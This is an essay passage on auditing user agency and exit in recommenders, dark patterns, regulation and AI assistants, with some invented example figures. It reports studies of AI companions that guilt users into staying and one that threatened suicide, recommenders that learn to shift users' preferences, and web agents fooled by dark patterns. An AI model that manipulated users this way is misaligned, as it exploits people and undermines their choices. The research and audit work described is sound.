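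The two studies measured different things. Each automated account repeatedly rejected one unwanted topic. Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they felt like it, on any subject, and the researchers counted later videos that resembled the rejected ones. The 88 per cent figure is closer to what a determined user can achieve, and the 11 per cent figure is closer to what people get from ordinary use. Judging whether users have control requires both figures, and the gap between them is a rough measure of how much persistence that control takes.

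Better controls could narrow the gap. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets people type requests such as "Movies with inclement weather" and adjusts their recommendations immediately. The researchers tested reachability by pairing users and measuring how closely one user's feed could approach the other's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the distance, and typed requests cut the remainder by about 30 to 45 per cent. A language model wrote the requests after seeing the target feed, so the test again measured what a skilled user could reach.

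The team then asked 19 members of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, to use both versions. On 7-point scales, they rated the version with typed requests higher for control (5.4 against 4.4) and for satisfaction with the recommendations (5.7 against 4.9). The share of films they marked as interesting hardly changed, at 16 per cent against 14. A company that tracked only that share would have missed most of the improvement users reported. However, 19 film enthusiasts are a small and unusual group.

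### A feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to always offer at least one version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). Profiling means using data about a person to predict what will interest them. A structural measure that checked only whether this option exists would find that the platforms comply.

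The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how hard the non-profiled feed was to use on Facebook and Instagram. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), Meta hid this feed behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. The apps also went back to the profiled feed when users reopened them. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court held that this resetting was a dark pattern, an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling (2026), having to choose again each time wore users down and infringed their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to make the choice permanent.

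Meta appealed, but Dutch users have been able to switch permanently to the non-profiled feed since 1 January 2026, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders*. If many more people stay on that feed in the Netherlands than in countries where the apps still reset the choice, low use elsewhere would be partly due to the effort of switching repeatedly rather than a preference for the profiled feed.

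The official audits had not warned of a problem. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first round of audit reports required by the Act, which the platforms published in late 2024. Meta's auditors concluded that Facebook users could select and change their recommender through an option that was "directly and easily accessible". TikTok's auditors reported that they could not gather enough evidence to tell whether the options had worked throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues add that the auditors could confirm that an alternative feed existed, but not that it stopped profiling. They recommend simulating users, much as Kaplan and colleagues did.

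*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) is the closest large experiment to a test of whether people are better off on such a feed. Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting American users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not change detectably. Because the researchers assigned the feed, the experiment shows the effects of using it but not the value of being able to choose it. A person may value being able to turn profiling off during an election even if they leave it on for the rest of the year.

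### When satisfaction measures disagree

Platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time. Using engagement to measure satisfaction assumes that people want what they engage with. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested that assumption on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They collected posts from users' engagement-ranked and chronological feeds and asked the users about both.

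The engagement ranking amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected, and said that the hostile ones made them feel worse about the other side. What users clicked on therefore differed from what they said they wanted. When the researchers re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but users may have seen fewer posts from the other side. Neither ranking shows what users could have obtained if they had tried.

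A harder problem arises when the recommender changes what people want. Suppose a user enjoys calm political videos at 6 out of 10 and furious ones at 5. After three weeks of furious videos, the user's enjoyment of them rises to 8 and stays there. Over ten weeks, calm videos would score 10 × 6 = 60 points and furious ones 3 × 5 + 7 × 8 = 71. A system that maximises the ten-week total will choose the furious videos. One that maximises only the next week's score will choose the calm ones, though it could still change people's tastes by accident.

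In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues simulated recommenders that learned to maximise long-term engagement. The recommenders did this partly by shifting simulated users' preferences. To prevent this, the team used past data to estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They then penalised the difference between those changes and ones they considered safe, such as changes likely to occur without the recommender's influence. Recommenders with the penalty avoided the manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

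The remedy depends on which changes in preference are treated as safe. A good recommender may develop someone's taste by introducing them to jazz, and treating every departure from the baseline as harm would penalise that too. The results also come from simulated users whose preferences followed rules the researchers had written, so they show that the incentive exists but not how strongly real platforms act on it.

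Reachability does not solve this problem, for much the same reason that goal-attainment power did not. If the user in the three-film example lost interest in documentaries, the highest probability they could achieve would still be 58 per cent. Satisfaction and reachability would both look healthy, even if the service had caused the change. This differs from an adaptive preference because the alternative would have stayed open while the user's wants changed. Detecting the change requires a record of what people wanted earlier, or a comparison group that used a different recommender.

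### Effort and awareness

Reachability also assumes that the user knows how the system will respond to every action. In the three-film example, the best way to get the comedy is to give a documentary 4 stars, and no ordinary user would guess this. A user who hated the documentary would also have to rate it falsely, which might distort later recommendations. Dean and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving each action a cost, which rises as a rating moves away from the user's existing rating or, for a new film, from the rating the system predicts. But this cost leaves out the time it takes to find the control and learn how it works.

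Many people do not know that the controls exist. In the YouTube study's survey of 300 American adults who used the site, 44 per cent were unaware of the "Not interested" button. An analyst can adjust for this. Suppose 56 per cent of users know about a control and half of those use it well. A documentary with a best-case probability of 58 per cent and a default of 9 per cent would then reach the average user with probability 0.28 × 58 + 0.72 × 9 = 23 per cent. This figure is more realistic, but it relies on a model of user behaviour, which reachability was designed to avoid, and a company could blame the low figure on its users. It is better to publish both the 58 and the 23 per cent figures.

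A low score can also mislead, because a film that the recommender will never suggest may be easy to find by typing its title into a search box, or on another service if the user can leave. The film is then still in the user's option set, but they have lost the chance of coming across it. This loss matters most for things people do not know to look for. A researcher could measure it in practice by asking volunteers to get an unfamiliar kind of film into their feed without searching for it, then recording how many succeed, how many actions they take and when the others give up.

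## Auditing how choices are presented

The assistant shows 3 of the 5 clinics in the patient's option set, and the patient has to book the other 2 directly. Choice architecture is the way options are ordered, worded, preselected and made easy or hard to take. It can change what people choose without adding or removing an option, so counting options will not reveal its effect.

### How an audit works

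An auditor starts by listing every decision that a service puts to its users, including ones they may not notice, such as whether to share their data. For each decision, the auditor records:

- which options appear, and in what order
- what happens if the user does nothing
- the wording, including labels such as "recommended" and claims about deadlines or other customers
- how many steps and how much time each option takes.

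The auditor can then compare the effort of accepting the service's proposal with the effort of refusing it. Time is usually a better measure of effort than the number of steps, because one phone call can take longer than ten taps.

These records describe the design but not its effect, which requires an experiment. The auditor randomly assigns users to the current design or to an alternative with the same option set. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of users who choose option i under the two designs, the design changes the choices of at least this share of users:

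½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It is a minimum because some users may switch in opposite directions and cancel each other out.

Suppose an audit of the clinic assistant finds the following. Clinics D and E are the two that open late.

| Clinic | Position on the screen | Steps to book | Time to book |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first, preselected and marked "recommended" | 1 | 10 seconds |
| B | second | 2 | 15 seconds |
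| C | third | 2 | 15 seconds |
| D | not shown | 7 | 9 minutes |
| E | not shown | 7 | 9 minutes |

A patient who works during the day needs 54 times as long to book a suitable clinic as to accept the recommended one. To test whether this difference in time affects choices, the auditor shows the current screen to 400 patients. Another 400 see all 5 clinics in random order, with nothing preselected and a link that calls clinic D or E.

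| | Current screen | Alternative screen |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A | 70% | 40% |
| Chose B | 18% | 22% |
| Chose C | 10% | 20% |
| Chose D or E | 2% | 18% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 10 | 9.0 | 8.9 |

In these invented results, the formula gives ½ × (30 + 4 + 10 + 16) = 30, so the choice of screen changes what at least 30 per cent of patients book. The increase for the late-opening clinics is 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. Satisfaction hardly differs between the screens. The auditor would need to test more versions, each changing one feature, to find out whether the label, the order or the missing clinics had the most effect.

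### Dark patterns on 11,000 shopping sites

The recording stage can be done at a large scale. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a program that visited about 53,000 product pages on roughly 11,000 English-language shopping sites, added items to the basket and went on to the checkout. They grouped similar pieces of text from these pages and read through the groups to find dark patterns.

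"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, about 11.1 per cent of those examined. Of these sites, 183 used outright deception, such as countdown timers that restarted after reaching zero. The study also identified 22 outside companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns, which may help explain how the same tricks spread to so many shops.

The 11.1 per cent figure probably underestimates how many sites used dark patterns in 2019, because the program analysed only text and stopped at the checkout. It would have missed a refusal button in faint grey, for example. But the researchers also counted messages such as "only 3 left", some of which may have been true and useful. A crawl also can't show whether any of these designs changed what people bought.

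### Mild and aggressive dark patterns

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured that effect in two experiments on large samples of American adults. In the first, participants answered questions about privacy. The researchers then falsely claimed to have enrolled them in a data protection plan that would charge a monthly fee after a free trial. Participants thought they were deciding about their own money until the researchers explained the deception at the end.

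The control group could accept or decline. The mild version preselected "Accept and continue (recommended)", and the only alternative was "Other options". Anyone who chose that had to select a statement saying they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version began the same way, but people who still refused then had to read up to three screens of information, with a 10-second countdown on each, and confirm their refusal again.

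| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Quit the survey | not reported | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Mood (higher is worse) | 2.96 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Felt free to refuse (7 is perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The mild version more than doubled acceptance without making people noticeably more annoyed. By the formula above, it changed the decisions of at least 15 per cent of participants. A company that tested both versions and watched only for complaints would reject the aggressive one and keep the mild one.

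Even the aggressive version worsened the mood only of people who declined the plan. One likely reason is that people who accepted early never saw the later screens. A company that surveys its customers hears only from people who accepted, so it might find no annoyance.

Asking people how free they felt to refuse worked somewhat better than asking about mood. In the mild group, the average rating fell from 6.2 to 5.8, which is still close to "perfectly free", even though the design more than doubled acceptance.

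The second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested dark patterns separately and in combination. Putting the price in small grey print roughly doubled acceptance and improved people's mood. A message saying only three trial memberships were left also improved mood but did not increase acceptance. Mood therefore did not reliably indicate whether a design had influenced people's choices.

Half of the participants also saw a confusing double negative, which asked whether they would prefer not to decline the plan. Of these, 33.4 per cent answered yes and so accepted it, but only half of those who accepted knew that they had. The rest couldn't report being unhappy with a choice they didn't know they had made.

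The results also cast doubt on using purchases to measure what people are willing to pay. The plan cost $8.99 a month for some participants and $38.99 for others, yet 19.8 per cent accepted at the lower price and 17.3 per cent at the higher one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, these decisions imply that nearly everyone who wanted the plan at $8.99 valued it at $38.99 or more. However, 73.7 per cent of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month, so some may have ignored a price they did not expect to pay.

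Averages hide who is most affected. Acceptance rose from 7.2 per cent without dark patterns to 17.8 per cent with them among people with no education beyond high school, but only from 17.8 to 22 per cent among people with a degree.

Both experiments offered one dubious product in a survey, so the exact figures may not apply to booking a doctor. The experiments in *Dark patterns in online shopping* support the general finding, since every dark pattern tested made hypothetical purchases more impulsive than those in a control group.

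### Sludge audits by governments

Governments also make options hard to take, often unintentionally. In *Sludge Audits* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "sludge" to mean excessive friction, such as paperwork and waiting, that keeps people from getting things they want or are entitled to. He proposes that public bodies and companies regularly catalogue this friction and remove whatever does more harm than good.

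The behavioural insights unit of the New South Wales government in Australia has published a method for doing this, in which staff map each step of a public service and estimate how much time and money people spend on it. Since the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, US federal agencies have had to estimate the time their forms take. By the late 2010s, these estimates added up to around 10 billion hours a year.

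An experiment by Eric Bettinger and colleagues (2012) with the tax preparation company H&R Block comes closer to measuring how many people give up than a count of hours spent on paperwork does. Staff helped some low-income families fill in the US application for student aid, using information from the tax return they had just prepared. Of the high school seniors in these families, 36 per cent completed two years of college within three years, compared with 28 per cent in the control group. Families who only received information about the aid they could get did no better than the control group.

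Every family could apply for aid throughout, so a structural measure based on eligibility would have shown no difference between the groups. A satisfaction survey of students receiving aid would have missed the young people whose families never finished the form.

Some friction is useful, though. A form may prevent fraud, and a waiting period may prevent a rash decision. A sludge audit therefore has to estimate each step's benefits as well as its burden, and the agency that designed the step may overestimate the benefits.

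### Testing AI assistants

A chatbot is harder to audit than a website because it presents the options anew in every reply. An auditor has to send it many requests and look for patterns in the answers. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) did this for 25 models with 3,000 simulated requests, 500 for each of six behaviours they believe support human agency.

An AI model, GPT-4.1, wrote 3,000 candidate requests for each behaviour and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups by similarity and used the most typical request from each. Another model, o3, graded the replies by starting at 10 and subtracting points for each listed fault.

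For example, a statistics student asked for help understanding a result without being told the explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment the student could run, asked guiding questions, and scored 10. Claude 3 Haiku explained the result. The deductions for its four faults totaled 18 points, so it scored 0.

| Behaviour | Average score | Some of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% | four newest models 62–81%, 12 older ones under 10% |
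| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, Anthropic 25.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% | xAI highest, at 50.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, xAI 17.8% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7% |

Companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants. But they show that newer models did not always score higher. Anthropic's models fell from about 90 per cent to below 25 per cent on social boundaries in one generation.

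The test of important decisions is the closest to choice architecture. Users asked the assistant to make a major decision, such as whether to quit a job, and said they would act on the answer. The assistant typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. This may steer people much as a "recommended" label on an option does.

The researchers checked the AI grader, o3, against three other AI models, which graded most of the same replies and ranked the assistants in nearly the same order. They also had 468 people assess 900 replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human judgment, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. o3 therefore agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another. But people's low agreement suggests that they have different ideas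 of what supports agency, which no grader can resolve.

Some of the scoring rules are debatable. In the test of value manipulation, a user might put a strange preference, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of money. The assistant lost points for steering them back towards the money, though a good friend might do the same. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets, and acknowledge that a single exchange can't show how an assistant affects someone over months.

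None of the six behaviours covers leaving out options, which is the clinic assistant's main fault. An auditor could test for this by sending the assistant 500 requests from simulated patients with known needs and recording how often it mentions a reachable clinic that meets the patient's needs. A reply that offered 3 family practices to someone who could only come in the evening would fail. The same test would suit an AI system that drafts shortlists for a committee.

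*DarkBench* (2025) tests for harmful behaviours, or "dark patterns", instead of supportive ones. Its 660 prompts cover six, including favouring the developer's own products, encouraging users to become attached, and "sneaking" (changing a text's meaning while rewriting or summarising it). Across 14 models, AI graders found dark patterns in 48 per cent of test conversations. The rate was lowest for sycophancy, at 13 per cent, and highest for sneaking, at 79 per cent.

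The researchers wrote these prompts to draw out dark patterns, so 48 per cent is not an estimate of how often the patterns occur in ordinary use. One of the six categories is producing harmful content, which does not necessarily steer the user's choices. The researchers acknowledge that their selection and definitions may reflect their own biases.

Assistants can also fall for dark patterns on the sites they visit for their users. *DECEPTICON* (2025) gave AI agents 700 web tasks with dark patterns built in. The patterns worked on the agents in over 70 per cent of tasks, compared with 31 per cent for people, and larger models were more susceptible. Agents have improved a lot since, so these rates may be out of date. Still, an audit that checks only what the assistant shows its user would miss this kind of manipulation. User complaints may not reveal it either, because a patient whose agent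 clicked through a misleading booking page would never have seen the page.

### EU law on manipulative design

European Union law already prohibits much manipulative design. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by the directive or by data protection law. The AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Steering a patient from one adequate clinic to another would seldom meet that threshold. According to Goodwin's *From Dark Patterns to Fair Play*, the AI Act otherwise imposes minimal obligations on chatbots.

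On 11 November 2026, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every business that deals with consumers online. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover in cases it enforces itself. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

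The proposal also lists ten dark patterns that would be illegal in all circumstances, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). A regulator could enforce this list using only the recording stage of an audit, because it would not have to prove that the design changed anyone's behaviour.

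The general ban covers interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise to "materially distort" their economic behaviour. Nothing on the clinic assistant's screen is false, so if a business ran the assistant, a regulator would probably have to argue that the screen distorts behaviour. Evidence that it changed at least 30 per cent of bookings would be useful, but a court would still have to decide whether an ordinary recommendation counts as material distortion.

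The proposal deals with addictive features mainly by letting users turn them off. Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and some interactions with AI. The Commission considered turning such features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that relying on an off switch leaves people to protect themselves and could repeat the failure of cookie banners. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in.

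The objection is persuasive, given Luguri and Strahilevitz's findings on small amounts of friction and the Amsterdam court's findings on Meta's resetting feed. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes two other provisions that could help. The proposal bans interface designs that undermine compliance with its digital rules, so companies could not lawfully hide the off switch. It also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so a design might be unfair even if nobody buys anything. Sibony and colleagues leave open how well the proposal would protect people who use AI agents.

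### Whether an audit needs a neutral baseline

Some clinic has to come first on the screen, and people tend to choose whichever comes first. If every presentation steers people, an auditor has no neutral design to compare against. In the clinic experiment, the assistant's developer could argue that the alternative screen steered 30 per cent of patients away from the best clinic. The auditor can't use the formula to refute this, because it gives the same result whichever screen is the baseline.

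One way to avoid the problem is to compare options within a single design. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a presentation to California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) proposes a symmetry principle. Under this principle, a company that asks "Are you sure?" when people decline must also ask when they accept. If it keeps asking people to turn location tracking on, it must just as often ask those who have it on to consider turning it off. US and Californian regulators already apply similar rules to some cancellations and privacy choices.

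Symmetry works well for yes-or-no decisions, but it doesn't determine how to order 5 clinics. Strahilevitz also allows companies to obstruct options that few consumers would want. This exception is sensible for a button that deletes an account, but it makes the audit depend on current preferences. If patients stopped asking for late appointments because the assistant never offered any, the exception would let the assistant keep hiding them.

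Listing the 5 clinics in random order is a more direct remedy. Over many patients, each clinic would come first 20 per cent of the time, so none would gain an overall advantage. But each patient would still see some clinic first and would lose the convenience of a good ranking, so random order is more useful as a comparison in an experiment than as a permanent design.

An auditor could also ask whose interests the steering serves. *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design* (2025) argues that the wrong is self-dealing, where a designer exploits a vulnerable user for its own benefit. On this view, the assistant may put clinic A first because it suits the patient, but not because A pays the highest commission. The auditor would look for evidence in contracts and ranking rules, and would not need a neutral screen. But a well-meaning assistant that took over every decision would pass this test, even though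 it could still disempower the user.

These approaches are designed to detect different harms. In *What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?*, Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar found that the dark-pattern literature has no single concern or consistent definition. An audit is easier to assess if the auditors name the harm they are looking for, such as wasted money, lost privacy or choices that people would not stand by.

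The last of these is the most relevant to disempowerment, and patients can supply the standard themselves. After patients book, the auditor could show them all 5 clinics with opening hours and let them switch freely. If 20 per cent of those who used the current screen switched, compared with 3 per cent of those who used the alternative, the current screen would be worse by the patients' own judgment. Some patients might keep their first choice out of habit, so the true difference could be larger.

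## Whether people can leave, and at what cost

A patient who dislikes what the assistant shows can stop using it. If leaving is easy, a bad design can do only limited damage, because patients will go elsewhere. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers of a worsening service can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. But exit can weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, and suggested that the customers most likely to complain had already switched.

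The same could happen with the assistant. If the most demanding patients go back to the phone, the developer hears fewer complaints, and the patients who can't leave may get worse service. A measure of exit therefore has to cover the people who would find leaving hardest as well as the average user.

### Five conditions for leaving

A right to leave can be worth very little. In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to their government by not emigrating. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is hardly free to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who wakes up on a ship at sea and can leave only by jumping overboard.

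Exit means leaving a service or arrangement for an acceptable alternative. An alternative must exist, and the person must know about it. Switching must take little time and money, the person must be able to bring their data and history, and the alternative must meet their needs. Suppose 100 patients want to stop using the clinic assistant, and a researcher records how far each one gets.

| Condition | Patients remaining | Share who pass this step |
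|---|---|---|
| A clinic still takes direct bookings | 100 | 100% |
| The patient knows which clinic does | 60 | 60% |
| The patient gets through within 15 minutes | 30 | 50% |
| The clinic can obtain the patient's records | 24 | 80% |
| The clinic offers the care the patient needs | 8 | 33% |

In these invented results, all 100 patients have the right to leave, but only 8 have a real exit. A patient who fails at any step stays, so the researcher should multiply the five shares rather than average them. The average is 65 per cent, which makes leaving look fairly easy.

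Whether patients can leave also depends on the care they need. The two clinics outside the assistant suit a patient who wants a late appointment, but one who needs a family practice or heart care can't leave, even if the clinics answer the phone quickly. People may also have forgotten how to manage without the service. The two clinics can take on a few patients who leave the assistant, but probably not the whole town.

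### Cancelling Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime members could always cancel and shop elsewhere. But the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their knowledge and made cancelling difficult.

Amazon internally called its Prime cancellation process "Iliad", after the Greek poem about the long siege of Troy. According to PBS, customers had to confirm on three pages that they wanted to cancel. EMARKETER's *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement with FTC over ‘deceptive’ Prime program* counts five pages on a computer and six on a phone, probably because it includes pages that did not ask for confirmation. The FTC also obtained documents in which employees discussed the problem, including a comment that described leading customers to unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer".

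Amazon settled in September 2025, soon after the trial began. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, provide a clear button for declining Prime, make cancelling similar to signing up, and pay for an independent monitor. According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), the company says it had already made these changes, in some cases years earlier, and that it always followed the law.

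The refund terms rely on behavioural measures, and they cover people whom a company counting renewals would have treated as satisfied customers. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon must search its records for people who tried to cancel and failed, including some who kept Prime after accepting an offer to stay. Members who used three or fewer benefits in a 12-month period after signing up automatically receive up to $51.

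Low use is imperfect evidence that a member is trapped, since someone might happily pay for a service they seldom need. People who used more benefits, up to 10, have to submit a claim, and they qualify only if they tried and failed to cancel or joined through one of the disputed sign-up pages. Combining records of use with records of failed attempts to cancel makes it less likely that a contented member is counted as trapped.

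### The click-to-cancel rule

In 2024 the FTC adopted a general "click to cancel" rule that would have required companies to make ending a subscription no harder than starting one. The rule closely resembles Strahilevitz's symmetry principle.

The FTC's 2024 rule was still not in effect in May 2026, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules with large economic effects. The agency began again on 11 March 2026, but it published no draft rule and asked whether a new one was necessary, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026). A 1973 rule remains in force, but it covers only plans such as book-of-the-month clubs.

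The FTC can still sue companies under older laws, as it did with Amazon. Steptoe (2026), another law firm, notes that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in 2025 that winning such cases protects consumers better than spending years on a rule. The Amazon settlement gives that view some support, but the case took four years from the start of the investigation, and the settlement binds only Amazon.

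Even a strict rule of this kind would deal only with the time and effort of leaving. A patient might cancel the clinic assistant with one click and still have nowhere to book a family doctor.

### AI companions that resist goodbyes

A service can also make leaving harder through conversation. AI companions are chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, and their users often say goodbye before closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the user in 1,200 short conversations on six companion apps, then say goodbye. Flourish, a wellness app, never responded to the goodbye with emotional manipulation. The other five apps did so in 37 per cent of cases on average, from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz.

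The team then had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies (the neutral one was made plainer) and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
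|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Promising one more thing kept people six times as long as a neutral farewell but did not make readers more inclined to quit. The needy and coercive replies were less effective and put people off. A company that tested all five replies and tracked its cancellation rate would probably keep the most effective one, as it would the mild dark pattern in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments.

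Greater enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer. When the team repeated the test with 1,160 people, those who received the "one more thing" reply were far more curious than those who received the neutral one, but expected no more enjoyment from continuing. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell, and in 75 per cent the person repeated that they meant to leave.

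The participants were paid and said goodbye because the experiment told them to, and an extra minute or so is a small loss. The intentions to quit were also about an imaginary app. The experiments are good evidence that time spent in an app can rise without any benefit to the user, but weaker evidence that people lose the ability to leave.

Ending a long relationship with an AI companion is a more serious test of whether people can leave. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need the users' care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. A sample this small can't show how common such threats are.

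Flourish's results suggest that developers can prevent this behaviour. Auditors can also test for it. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests for companion chatbots, includes scenarios in which a user asks to stop and the chatbot must let them leave. In one published example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, playing a bartender, closes the user's tab and wishes them a safe trip home.

### Moving an assistant's memory

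General-purpose assistants make leaving difficult in a less dramatic way. After months of use, an assistant may have stored someone's preferences, family details and unfinished projects. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that losing this history makes switching harder, both practically and psychologically, and that strong rights to transfer it would make switching easier. European law has included a right to data portability since 2018, but it covers data that people provided, and regulators have interpreted it as excluding what a company inferred about them. That exclusion could matter a good deal for assistants, because *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT has much more control than its users over what goes into its memory.

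Companies have a reason to help people switch from rivals, and Google and Anthropic both offer tools for importing memory from other assistants. In the quickest method, the user asks the old assistant to summarise everything it knows about them and pastes the answer into the new one. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* advertises that this takes less than a minute. Gemini users can also download their full chat history from another service and upload it, which may take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

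The slower method may be worth the wait. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, gave two small models 48 invented histories and asked 160 questions about each. They compared each model's answers from its own notes with its answers from the other model's notes. Using the other model's notes raised one model's accuracy by 9.9 percentage points and lowered the other's by 13.3, probably because one model took better notes. Repairs to inherited notes without the original history never restored 90 per cent of the new model's normal performance. Repairs that used the history did so in 34 of 48 cases when switching in one direction.

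Current assistants are far more capable than the models in this experiment, so the exact figures will not apply to them. But no assistant can recover a fact that the previous one left out of its summary, and the company losing the customer has little incentive to make that summary complete.

Goyal and Ray's method would also work as a test of how much is lost when someone switches assistants. Suppose a new assistant correctly answers 12 of 20 questions about a patient using imported notes, and 18 of 20 using notes it made itself from the same full history. By this measure, the import preserved 12/18, or 67 per cent, of what the new assistant could have used from the full history. Using the same assistant for both scores keeps its general ability from affecting the result.

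Some people want more from a restored AI companion than accurate facts. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes Chinese users whose companions changed or vanished during a regulatory transition. Some users who recovered their conversations felt that the companion had returned, while others called it a copy or a stranger. One user complained that the companion referred to events that had never happened.

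### Quitting alone and quitting together

Deleting TikTok takes a few seconds, and most users would lose little data they care about. They may stay because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured this effect among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked students how much they would need to be paid to quit TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept using it. They then asked how much students would need to be paid, or would pay, to have all participating students at their university quit, themselves included. Some answers could determine real payments, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

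| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| To quit when others have also been offered payment to quit | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| For everyone to quit, including themselves | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows differ because they start from different alternatives. Let u(1, X) be the value of using an app when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) the value of not using it. If u(0, 0), the value of a world without the app, is zero and the app is free, then:

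Individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

Surplus from the app's existence = u(1, X)

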